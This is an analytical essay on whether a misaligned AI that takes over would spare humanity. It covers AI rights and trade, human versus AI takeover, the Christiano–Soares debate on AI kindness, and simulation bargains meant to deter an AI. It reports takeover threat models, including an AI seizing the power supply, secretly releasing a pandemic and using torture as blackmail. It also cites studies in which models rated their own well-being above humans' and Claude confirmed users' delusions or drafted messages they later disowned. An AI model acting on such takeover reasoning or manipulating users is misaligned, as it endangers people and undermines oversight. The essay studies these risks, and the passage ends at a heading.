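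Humans and AIs can both gain from trade. For example, an AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan on episode 44 of the podcast AXRP, Salib explained that a treaty not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because if either side broke it, no court would be left to hear the case. A court could, however, enforce a contract for a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AIs to be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can.

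In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking an opponent that didn't fight back. Peace is then the better choice for both, provided each expects the other to keep it.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 regardless of how much it earned from trade beforehand. A real AI would keep its earlier profits, so it would have to compare the gain from attacking with the value of future trades. Suppose it has made 10,000 profitable trades and expects only 1,000 more. Those are worth 3,000, less than the 5,000 from attacking, so it would do better to attack. A long history of peaceful trade therefore does not protect humans once the AI expects little further trade.

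Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would just mean more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade is worth a fraction *δ* of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth

3 / (1 − *δ*)

Trading forever is worth more than 5,000 only if the value falls by less than 0.06 percent from one trade to the next. If it falls by 0.1 percent, trading forever is worth 3,000. A 0.1 percent chance per trade that relations break down for good has the same effect. This doesn't refute the model, because trades might be very frequent or become more valuable over time, but peace requires a more patient AI than the figure of 1,667 suggests.

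The two sides also have to trust each other. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains stable even with rights in place, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. The payoffs show how much trust is necessary. If future trade is worth *V* to an AI, trading beats attacking only if the AI thinks the probability that humans will keep the peace is above

1,000 / (*V* − 4,000)

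The AI has to be 99.9 percent sure that humans will cooperate if 1,667 trades lie ahead, 50 percent sure if 2,000 do, and only 10 percent sure if 4,667 do. Rights would achieve very little if AIs didn't expect people to honour them, but a large and growing trade could continue despite considerable suspicion. Salib and Goldstein think that changing the law in advance would itself signal that people meant to cooperate.

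The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from human societies. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Studies linking trade between countries to peace outnumber those finding the opposite by about two to one. These results make it believable that trade promotes peace, but neither the Indian traders nor the Israeli voters were dealing with someone who could soon do without them, as AIs might with humans.

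### When trade stops protecting people

Comparative advantage might leave people with work to sell even after AIs outdo them at everything. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI obsessed with finding prime numbers, which might hire people to maintain its servers because computing time used to steer repair robots would mean fewer primes.

This works if the AI is short of chips, which people don't need to live. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy. Salib and Goldstein say the AI would then do best to seize the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark", though they hope a capable AI would build fusion reactors and escape the shortage. If it doesn't, Yudkowsky's objection in MIRI's sunlight essay applies, and people's work may be worth less to the AI than the sunlight they live on.

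Trade also protects people less when AIs have less to lose from war. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20 percent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side expects to get 40 percent by fighting, so making peace would give them another 20 percent to share. If the AI instead has a 99 percent chance of winning, it expects about 79 percent from war and people expect 0.8 percent. Both would still gain from a deal, but the AI could insist on one that left people with 1 percent. That might be enough for everyone to live well, as Barnett expects. But if war destroyed almost nothing, the AI would have almost no reason to make a deal.

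Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights concerns AIs of roughly human ability, with wide margins in both directions. If AIs could overpower humanity at will, they say, granting or withholding rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." They say rights would make things worse only if an AI of middling power received them, used them to grow stronger, and became so strong that it no longer feared people or gained from trading with them. One reader of the article thought exactly this would happen.

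To prevent it, Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They would also develop ways to deter an attack, such as an off-switch that works some of the time or a system that cripples production of advanced chips if AIs take over. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that existing law would still allow people to shut down a dangerous AI that had rights, as long as the procedure was fair. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AIs more rights, including inalienable ownership of the computing resources they need to exist. This would make AIs more secure but would be hard to combine with an off-switch that people could use.

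Barnett makes a similar case for rights in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He imagines an AI of about human ability that wants only to make paperclips. If it steals or fights, people may shut it down, and then it makes none. If it can own property, it can buy paperclips openly and has no need to deceive anyone. A commenter replies that the same AI might make even more paperclips by secretly releasing a pandemic, if it was unlikely to get caught. Whatever limits the law sets, some AIs will gain by breaking them and will look for ways to. The commenter adds that people rarely plot like this because nearly all of them badly want to fit in, and that AIs may not have that desire.

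Barnett answers that the law only needs to make cooperation worthwhile for the great majority of misaligned AIs, which he thinks is feasible. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational parties go to war because bargaining fails, not just because they want different things. But one cause of failure Fearon described was a shift in power. A side that is getting weaker has a reason to fight early, because it can't trust its rival to keep today's bargain once the rival is stronger. People facing rapidly improving AIs would be in that position. And even if most AIs obeyed the law, a single one that started a pandemic could do enormous harm.

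Barnett and the commenter disagree partly about how closely AIs would watch each other. A paperclip maker surrounded by AIs that want order would find it hard to hide a laboratory, but if most AIs didn't care whether people died, they would have much less reason to look for it.

Giving AIs rights could also bring peace without preserving human influence. A reader of the online version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. Goldstein answered that this would depend largely on whether people kept an absolute or comparative advantage in producing something. Without one, people would have only the capital they started with, and AIs would probably be better at investing theirs.

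### How bad comfortable survival would be

Even if trade or law keeps people safe and comfortable, Nesov considers it a huge loss for AIs to permanently control nearly everything else, because humanity would lose most of the cosmic endowment and the growth it would have allowed. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he objects to how few resources humanity would get, not to superintelligence itself. He expects superintelligence to govern any future in which humanity survives, including the good ones, and he thinks weaker minds could still make their own decisions, much as people do while obeying the laws of physics.

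He also thinks humanity could avoid the loss by waiting. If AIs would leave people a tiny share of the universe ten years from now, people could delay building them, perhaps for 1,000 years, until they knew how to keep much more. At Ord's rate, waiting that long would lose one part in 5 million of the reachable universe, or about 800 galaxies out of 4 billion.

Everyone alive today would also die during those 1,000 years, unless medicine improved dramatically without superintelligence. Someone who cares mainly about living people would therefore consider the delay a terrible choice. Nesov doubts that this motivates many of those in a hurry, since so few of them arrange to have their bodies frozen for later revival. That seems unfair, because a person can want very much to live and still doubt that freezing would work. The commenter who compared a reconstruction of himself to a twin brother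 also doubted that the storage would survive a period of upheaval.

The same moral difference affects how people compare disempowerment with extinction. In one online discussion, a commenter called the gap between the two practically infinite. The person who had raised the subject agreed that extinction was much worse, but didn't want humanity to live like a pet in a zoo. A participant in another discussion said the cosmic endowment made up about 95 percent of what they cared about, so losing it peacefully would probably be about as bad as losing it in a violent takeover.

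Suppose humanity must choose between surviving comfortably around a single star and taking a gamble with a 1 percent chance of gaining the whole reachable universe and a 99 percent chance that everyone dies. Someone who values the future strictly in proportion to its resources should gamble, because 1 percent of 4 billion galaxies is 40 million galaxies. Someone who cares only about living people should refuse. Someone who places 95 percent of the value in those resources and 5 percent in people surviving comfortably should also refuse, because the gamble would need more than a 5 percent chance of success to be worth taking. A person can therefore see disempowerment as an enormous loss and still strongly prefer it to a large risk of extinction.

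Barnett's moral argument also conflicts with Nesov's view. If AIs are moral patients and live well, the galaxies they use are not wasted, even if humanity gets none of them. Nesov counts AIs as part of humanity's future only if people would endorse them after careful reflection. But nobody knows whether AIs have interests that matter morally. Salib and Goldstein note that philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough for a being to have such interests or whether it must also feel pleasure or pain, and that scientists have no settled theory of consciousness.

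Barnett argues partly from preference utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better the more beings get what they want. On that view, a galaxy full of paperclips could be a great success if sophisticated enough AIs wanted it. Many people would take that as a reason to reject the theory. Even if AIs count morally, it doesn't follow that they should get almost everything. Their interests might justify a generous share of the universe, and people could give them that share without losing control over the rest.

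### Rule by AI or by a few people

In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson says he suspects that a small group of people using obedient AIs to seize power for themselves would be worse than an AI takeover. Evolution often rewarded selfishness or cruelty in people, and everyday life sometimes still does. Developers reward AIs for seeming kind and honest, and can watch them far more closely than anyone can watch a person. Davidson therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person.

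An AI that seizes power, however, is unlikely to be average. Its takeover would show that attempts to align it had at least partly failed. Davidson also thinks AIs' values are harder to predict than people's, so the worst AIs could be much worse than the worst people. This could reverse the comparison. Suppose people's values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AIs' values have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. If any person or AI scoring below −2 seizes power when they can, the people who do so average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6, even though the average AI is better than the average person.

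Davidson then questions whether an AI would seize power because it has bad values. Training might give it good aims for the world but fail to make it reluctant to take over in order to achieve them. The people most likely to seize power are often self-obsessed, and some are vengeful or sadistic. He thinks AIs are less likely to have these traits. He also expects human rulers to make more disastrous mistakes, though he concedes that they could avoid these by taking advice from AI, and that they would have less reason to mistreat anyone once their power was secure.

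The note includes a serious objection to its own argument. Future AIs may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward them for getting things done, with much less training in kindness. Such AIs might work hard and efficiently but use much of the future for things people would find worthless. The good manners of a chatbot in 2025 are weak evidence of how these AIs would use absolute power.

Davidson mainly compares how well each kind of ruler would use the long-term future. The answer may be different for the people alive at the time. A human dictator needs a habitable planet and would probably want other people around, while Greenblatt expects an AI takeover to kill about half of humanity. Someone who cares mainly about living people might therefore prefer the human dictator, unless they feared cruelty more than death.

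## Why a misaligned AI might spare people

Like a human dictator, an AI in power might need people, at least for a while. In an economic model, Thompson (2025) finds that a greedy superintelligence would often stop short of taking everything, because people could flee to a rival AI or produce less. Those reasons disappear once people produce nothing the AI wants. People would then have to hope that it cared about them slightly for their own sake, or that somebody else gave it an incentive to spare them. Even a very weak motive of either kind could be enough if Greenblatt is right that keeping people alive would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources.

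### Kindness as a by-product

In his 2023 exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that a misaligned AI might care slightly about people. He defines kindness narrowly as a willingness to spend some resources on helping weak beings that already exist get what they want. He thinks humanity would collectively spend much more than a millionth of its resources this way. Anyone confident that an AI would not spend even a trillionth therefore expects it to be at least a million times less kind than the only intelligent species we have observed.

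He also thinks that messy minds have many chances to end up a little kind. Suppose training leaves an AI with 100 separate drives, each with a 1 percent chance of including some concern for weak beings. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one drive includes it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

With ten drives the probability is about 10 percent, but if the drives are fully correlated it is only 1 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on an AI's motives having separate origins. Christiano adds that training would hardly ever select against a trace of kindness, because a trace that small almost never affects a system's performance.

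He argues that any species about to build a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would be kind, even if the species wasn't kind itself, so people didn't pick kindness just because they happen to have it. This is his answer to the possible objection that he mistakes a human quirk for a general rule, like someone who expects AIs to enjoy music because people do.

Soares thinks human kindness arose from peculiar circumstances. It helped our ancestors win allies and trust, but an AI could get the same benefits from a reputation for honesty, or by letting others inspect how it works. Even a mind that adopted some of its partners' goals could do so in many ways, depending on how patient it is and which kinds of cheating it notices. People may also feel empathy because they use the same mental machinery to understand others as to understand themselves, which makes imagining someone's pain a little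 painful. An AI with separate machinery could fully understand someone's pain without being bothered by it.

Christiano thinks this sort of list supports his own side. If ten accidents of history each made people kinder, kindness has at least ten possible sources, and AI development will have its own accidents. Developers reward AIs for treating people well and train them to imitate humans who are known to be kind. He accepts that evolution shaped human motives before people were very clever, while developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, and that this difference is important. If kindness is a serious handicap for long enough during that training, it will disappear.

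An AI's consideration for people could also disappear when it examines its own motives. Soares imagines an AI that notices it is considerate only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. It could resolve the inconsistency by extending its consideration to everyone or by dropping it. The choice might depend on some small detail of how the AI settles conflicts between its goals. A sceptic in a later discussion suspects that the AI would neglect people because every calculation gets harder if it has to account for them. That objection seems weak once an AI has moved people somewhere safe, since most of its plans for distant galaxies would not need to account for them.

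### Caring about the wrong thing

An AI might care about people and still give them a future they would hate. Soares says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could instead turn the fish into creatures that understood friendship. A slightly kind AI might likewise use the resources it set aside for humans on something similar that it liked better, such as an optimised imitation of people. Another participant in the exchange suggests that an AI built from a language model might favour minds that were better than ours at producing internet text.

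Granting people's wishes could go wrong too. Soares expects many people would ruin their own lives if their wishes were granted, and an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. He thinks an AI would have to work out what people would want if they were wiser, and that very few forms of caring would lead it to do that.

Christiano thinks this sets the bar far too high. If ordinary people tried to help some creatures that plainly hated it, the people would try something else. Respect for what others say they want, and for their right to run their own lives, is enough to rule out killing them, without any theory of what they would want on reflection. A commenter adds that someone afraid of ruining an alien society can always leave it alone.

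Christiano seems to have the stronger argument here, at least about death. An AI that lets people refuse its help can misunderstand them badly without doing them much harm. But he assumes that an AI that cares about people would let them refuse, and one that cared about human beauty or human happiness might not. Christiano partly persuaded Soares, who by the end of the exchange was somewhat more inclined to expect a misaligned AI to keep people and warp them instead of killing them. Greenblatt would count much of that warping as death.

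### Training on human writing

Most of that argument is about minds in general, but the first AIs able to take over may well be developed from language models, which first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge from statistical patterns in that writing, and that this lets them focus on what is relevant. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, does not apply to them. He also thinks they lack the drives for survival and dominance that evolution gave living things.

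This makes an AI more likely to have some concern for people than a mind drawn at random. It doesn't guarantee it, since a model must also learn to predict cruel and indifferent writers, and it can describe kindness accurately without acting on it. A misaligned AI is also, by definition, one whose training went wrong somewhere, so whether it would spare people after a takeover depends on whether a little concern survived that failure.

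The values a language model picks up from human writing depend on which texts it is trained on. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how much of the training text described AIs behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45 percent to 9 percent. The later training that turns such a model into an assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them. Part of what a model picks up from human writing is therefore an expectation of how AIs behave.

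Findings on how models value people are mixed. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises research in which models stated many separate preferences, which were surprisingly consistent with one another, and more so in larger models. In some contexts the models valued their own well-being above humans' well-being, and they valued human lives unequally depending on where people lived. *Institutional AI* also describes a 2023 study in which Takemoto gave models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should save. Like most humans, the models preferred to save people over pets and more lives over fewer, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed notably from human judgments.

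An AI with these biases would be an unjust ruler, but it might still spare everyone. Suppose it gave its own interests a million times the weight of humanity's and divided its resources in that proportion. People would get about a millionth of the resources, a thousand times more than the billionth they might need. The argument is weakest in assuming that the AI would divide its resources this way, because an AI that always chose the option it gave more weight would give people nothing.

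Most tests of how well trained-in concern lasts have looked at concern for animals. These tests are relevant to people because people under a superintelligence would be in roughly the animals' position. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a way to instil compassion with 2,200 synthetic documents. The documents present animal welfare as something that competent institutions naturally take into account, without telling the model to care about animals. Citing trusted institutions worked especially well.

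Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, took a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that had already been through compassion training of this kind. They trained it further on either general helpfulness or computer programming, and did so in two ways, by having it imitate good answers and by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. They then tested its compassion for animals:

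| Method of further training | Score after helpfulness training | Score after programming training |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating good answers | 35.7% | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.4% | 71.9% |

All the further training was in English, but in other languages too, the model trained on programming was ahead of the one trained on helpfulness, by 26 percentage points compared with 32 in English. The gap disappeared on a separate multilingual test of moral reasoning under uncertainty.

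Davidson worries that future AIs will learn mostly from automated tasks, with little training in kindness. In this experiment, technical training reduced compassion less than helpfulness training did, which is mildly reassuring on his point. The result is also a warning that developers can weaken one good trait while teaching another, and may not notice unless they test for it.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) is more relevant to Soares's worry about self-examination. In its experiment, several models repeatedly modified themselves, with nine runs for each model. A value counted as universal if every model embraced it in at least five of its runs. Three values met this threshold, but safety did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not name safety as a value in any of its runs, although the Claude models did treat it as an operating rule. GPT-4o kept using the vocabulary of the universal values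 for more than 100 rounds, but by then a blind judge could not tell its successive changes apart. A model that repeats itself will look stable, so this is weak evidence that its values would survive real changes.

None of these models could take over anything, and a much more capable AI might revise its values in ways they cannot. A questionnaire scored in percentages is also too coarse to detect a motive on which an AI would spend only a billionth of its resources, so a score of zero would not prove Christiano wrong. A high score would not prove him right either, because nobody has tested whether these models would sacrifice people in exchange for a galaxy.

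### Selling people to aliens

An AI that cared nothing for people might still preserve them to trade. Before destroying Earth's surface, it could scan human brains and store the scans in very little space. Millions of years later, its territory might meet that of an alien civilisation, and some of the aliens might pity the species that had built the AI. They could offer it matter or energy in exchange for the scans and then give the people somewhere to live. The AI would gain more of whatever it wanted. *why asi might preserve its progenitors* likewise suggests that the prospect of fast-expanding aliens could lead a superintelligence not to destroy humanity at once.

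Soares takes the possibility that aliens would pay an AI for humans more seriously than most other hopes of outside payment, but finds little comfort in it. Many kinds of beings might bid, and few would be friendly to humans. The aliens might also want to improve people by their own standards. And an AI that expected to sell only scans of people would not need to keep anyone alive until the sale.

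### Bargains without contact

Two parties may also be able to strike a deal without meeting. Suppose two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. Each can work out that the other will make the same choice, so both do better by cooperating, even though neither can affect the other. AI researchers call this kind of deal acausal trade. The programs don't have to be identical, but each side's choice must depend on an accurate prediction of the other's.

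Some people have hoped that an AI would spare its makers in return for building it. Soares responded in an essay on decision theory, using the example of an AI playing against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The AI has no reason to cooperate, because the rock does the same thing regardless. People who switch on an AI they don't understand are like the rock. If they understood it well enough to release it only if it would be generous later, they could probably use the same skill to build an AI that wanted good things for them anyway.

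Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, accepts much of this and looks for the payment elsewhere. His plan goes as follows:

1. Some civilisation like ours succeeds in aligning its AI and comes to control a large part of the universe.
2. It simulates many societies that are about to build powerful AI, well enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over.
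3. If the AI in a simulation stops other dangerous AIs, leaves people free on Earth for at least a billion years and binds itself to do so, the civilisation gives it ten real planets. If it harms people or first tries to find out whether its world is real, it gets at most a computer to run on.
4. An AI that takes over a real Earth can't tell which situation it is in, so it spares people in case it is in a simulation.

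Say the AI thinks there is a probability *q* that it is in one of these simulations. By sparing people it gains ten planets if it is, and loses one if it is not. Mercy is worthwhile if

10*q* > 1 − *q*

which means that *q* has to be more than 1/11, or about 9 percent. The AI must bind itself early, before it is clever enough to find out, and the promise then holds even after it learns that its world is real.

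The idea predates Matolcsi's plan. He traces it to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007, and *Message to Any Future AI* proposes leaving messages that would make an AI suspect its world was a test of its benevolence. Matolcsi published his plan partly so that a future AI would find it and conclude that some people really meant to pay.

### Whether anyone would pay

Soares had already argued that an AI would recognise the real world, because it contains far more computing power than any simulation people could build, and a convincing explanation of where the AI came from. Matolcsi replies that this is true of simulations run by people today, but not of those a civilisation controlling many galaxies could run. Soares also asked why simulators would reward mercy rather than, say, a universe full of molecular corkscrews. Matolcsi thinks the descendants of a species like ours would be more interested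 than most in simulating Earth on the brink of powerful AI. That is plausible, but an AI could only guess how much more interested they would be.

His next problem is how many failures each success would have to pay for. Suppose one civilisation in ten succeeds, so that each success must cover nine failures. At ten planets for one, that comes to 90 planets, which is nothing to a civilisation with billions of galaxies. But Greenblatt thinks an AI would mainly lose time by sparing people, and at Ord's rate a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe. Ten times that loss, paid for each of *N* failures, takes up this share of the successful civilisation's universe:

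10*N* / 60,000,000,000

If nine civilisations fail for each one that succeeds, the share is between one and two billionths of everything. If only one in a billion succeeds, the share rises to a sixth. The plan can therefore work if the odds of success are quite low, but not if they are extremely low.

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, history keeps splitting into branches. A person who gives humanity a 20 percent chance need not believe that it succeeds in 20 percent of them, because the outcome may already be nearly fixed without people knowing which way. Soares suspects that the odds are this extreme. If success would take 75 lucky coin flips, humanity succeeds in only one branch in 2⁷⁵. If each successful branch had 4 billion galaxies of about 100 billion stars each and offered all of them, there would be about a hundredth of a star for each doomed branch.

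Matolcsi answers that the rescuers could come from branches that split off earlier. Fifty years ago a little luck could have changed who was born, and Soares agrees that 75 coin flips that far back could change a lot. But rescuers from those branches would have more doomed worlds to consider and less attachment to any one of them. They would also face competition, since another AI might offer our AI more to make staples instead.

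A commenter points out that an AI that had won could copy the method by simulating young AIs and rewarding them for being ruthless, with far more resources than the few successful civilisations have. Matolcsi thinks an AI that values planets in proportion to their number would not outbid people who will give ten planets to save one, because the reward uses up the resources, rather than the simulation.

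Other commenters doubt that people would keep the promise. Once they and their families were safe, people might no longer want to give up planets to help strangers, just as an adult ignores a childhood vow to spend every penny on comic books. Matolcsi replies that an adult might well honour a vow to spend one hundred-millionth of a fortune that way. Even a 50 percent chance that people will keep the promise may be enough, since they would only need to offer twice the reward.

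After a long private discussion, Soares conceded two points. He had claimed that the simulators would have to work out exactly which doomed civilisations had existed, and he accepted that they would not. He also accepted that the share of rescuers acting under a bargain rather than on a whim was not negligible. He still thinks the plan amounts to a sale to aliens, and he expects the resulting future to be weird rather than nice. Matolcsi claims only that the plan counts against being more than 80 percent sure that AI would kill literally everyone. An AI might still kill billions while taking over, or might never take an argument about simulations seriously.

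### Payment for harm

Anyone who can reward an AI for sparing people can also reward it for doing something else to them. A buyer of brain scans might want subjects for experiments, and simulators might reward an AI for reshaping humanity to their taste. In the notes from Redwood Research, Greenblatt finds it unclear why distant beings would care about hurting this particular powerless group. He mentions threats as an exception, because hurting people could put pressure on someone who cares about them.

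Successful civilisations that promise planets to any AI that spares its makers could invite blackmail. An AI with no interest in people might threaten to torture them unless it gets more. One commenter on Matolcsi's plan called acausal trade potentially very scary and advised him to promise only to think about it carefully later. Matolcsi agreed that he should not commit unconditionally while nobody knows how to deal with blackmail. He would make only offers that left an AI better off than if nobody had simulated it, which keeps his side from making threats but doesn't stop others from making them.

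### Evidence that would move each side

Christiano has said that his comparison with humans would be much weaker if training made kindness a real handicap and traces of it vanished as AIs grew more capable. Researchers could look for this by repeating experiments like that of Seawell and colleagues on much larger models, with people in place of animals and with tasks in which considerate behaviour lowers the score. They could also ask models to give up more and more of something they want in order to keep a small group of people alive. If models always abandoned the group once the sacrifice reached some fixed amount, that would support the analogy of the shopper who never buys apples. If they kept setting aside a small share however much was at stake, that would support Christiano and Greenblatt's view.

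Soares doubts that an AI's concern for people would be the right kind, so evidence that the concern lasts would not be enough for him. The most relevant test would give a capable model the means and a reason to improve people against their wishes, with no sign that anyone was watching. A model that held back because people objected would have the restraint that Christiano counts on. The evidence would be stronger if the model's internals showed that it held back because of those objections, and not because of a guess about what its developers wanted to see.

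Researchers can test how AIs reason about friendly aliens or successful human civilisations, though no experiment can show whether these exist. They can test whether a model gives up something real for a reward that only a simulator could give, and whether it still does so when the imagined simulator wants people harmed. If capable models ignored both offers, there would be less reason to hope that outside rewards would protect people, and less reason to fear blackmail. Signs that alignment is easier than it looks would suggest that more of Matolcsi's rescuers exist, but also that people are less likely to need them.

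## What can be measured of human influence today

Nobody can safely test what an AI would do with absolute power, but a gradual loss of human influence would begin with ordinary use of AI, where researchers have started looking for it. They have studied what people hand over to chatbots, how much chatbots change people's minds, and whether professionals who rely on AI lose their skills. Companies and statisticians also publish figures on how much work AI does and what happens to jobs.

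### Handing judgment to a chatbot

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking the economy above nature when that isn't their own view, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

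A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. A doctor's appointment has such potential too, because the doctor controls the medicines and much of what the patient knows. Whether it disempowers the patient depends on whose interests the doctor serves.

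A small AI model first discarded conversations with no bearing on the matter, such as routine coding, and kept 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe for beliefs, value judgments and actions. A person who now and then asks the AI's opinion on a moral matter gets a mild rating for value judgments, and one who systematically leaves such matters to it gets a severe one. The approximate rates among all 1.5 million conversations, from Anthropic's summary of the study, are:

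| What the AI could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates depend heavily on the subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating for at least one kind of distortion (the figure in Anthropic's summary is nearer 9.5 percent), as did about 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1 percent for software development, which came up in about 40 percent of all conversations.

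In severe cases, Claude confirmed people's beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were stalking them, labelled partners as narcissists and told users to leave them, or wrote whole courtships message by message, with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Of the 1.5 million conversations, roughly 720 (0.048 percent) showed signs that a person had actually adopted a distorted belief, and roughly 270 (0.018 percent) showed signs that a person had acted against their own values. Some people who had sent a message Claude drafted came back to complain that "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted a false belief kept believing it.

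Anthropic stresses that users actively asked for this kind of help and that Claude obliged without pushing them in any particular direction. Users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or down, and conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion got higher approval than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but stayed above average when they had taken on a false belief.

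This matters because developers have used human approval to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to invite disempowering answers. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not much change how common disempowering answers were, which suggests that such training neither makes the problem much worse nor removes it.

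The researchers rated more than 500,000 conversations with user feedback from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 percent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain all of the increase. But people don't leave feedback at random. Suppose 10,000 users leave feedback, 4,000 of them to report simple failures, and 300 of the conversations are disempowering. If a better model cuts the failure reports to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the share of disempowering conversations rises from 3 percent to 4.3 percent. Sharma and colleagues recognise this possibility and don't claim to know the cause.

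The severe rates are also open to question. In a check of just 50 conversations, Opus's ratings were within one step of human raters' 96 percent of the time but matched them exactly only 74 percent of the time. Opus gave about 1,140 of the 110,233 conversations a severe rating for beliefs. If it wrongly gave that rating to just 1 in 200 of the conversations it read, about half of the severe cases would be mistakes, and 50 conversations are too few to reveal an error that rare. The study also doesn't compare Claude with the sources people would otherwise have consulted, such as friends, who also call ex-partners toxic, or newspapers, which print horoscopes.

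Under the study's definition, people lose influence when an AI's advice leads them away from what they care about, not merely when they ask for advice or follow it exactly. The loss is hardest to undo when they can't tell it has happened or can't manage without the AI. About 1 in 2,500 conversations showed severe dependence, in which people couldn't manage without the AI.

Sharma and colleagues connect their findings with gradual disempowerment through the workplace. Before people compete with fully independent AIs, they will compete with other people who use AI. If these teams of people and AI win because they are faster, while their output drifts away from what their human members value, more and more of the important work will drift too. The study doesn't test this, and Sharma and colleagues accept that people could gradually lose influence with or without much situational disempowerment.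 Their measure would also track the process poorly, because it registers almost nothing in programming, the subject people most often bring to Claude.

### Changing people's minds

A chatbot could also influence people who haven't asked for its opinion. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to spend the next eight weeks arguing against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

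The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, open persuasion would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and covert persuasion by about 1, which was too small to distinguish from zero in the study.

The covert chatbot had few chances to raise its topic. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a topic that touches on jobs and money, but the chatbot raised it in only 3.4 percent of conversations. Four in ten people never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. This rarity only partly explains the small effect, which was an estimated 0.068 standard deviations even among people who encountered the arguments. The third of users whose earlier chats had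 offered the most chances to raise the topic encountered more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The relevant sentences came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Open persuasion is stronger, but its effect fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months, while the effect of expert human persuaders fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on what people do as well as what they think.

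People change each other's minds all the time without anyone losing influence, but they would lose it if one hidden source moved a great many of them in the same direction and they could not notice or correct it. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to find it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, and weekly surveys showed no clear build-up of its effect. This is good evidence that a company could not secretly change a country's opinions by adding a few lines to its chatbot's instructions.

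The experiment is weaker evidence about a misaligned AI with other means of influence, because it covered one issue for eight weeks and the chatbot had no special training in persuasion and no control over what else people read. Chatbots also have few chances to influence people's politics, mainly because most people rarely discuss politics with them. A minister who asks an AI to summarise every policy paper gives it a chance each time.

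### Losing the ability to check

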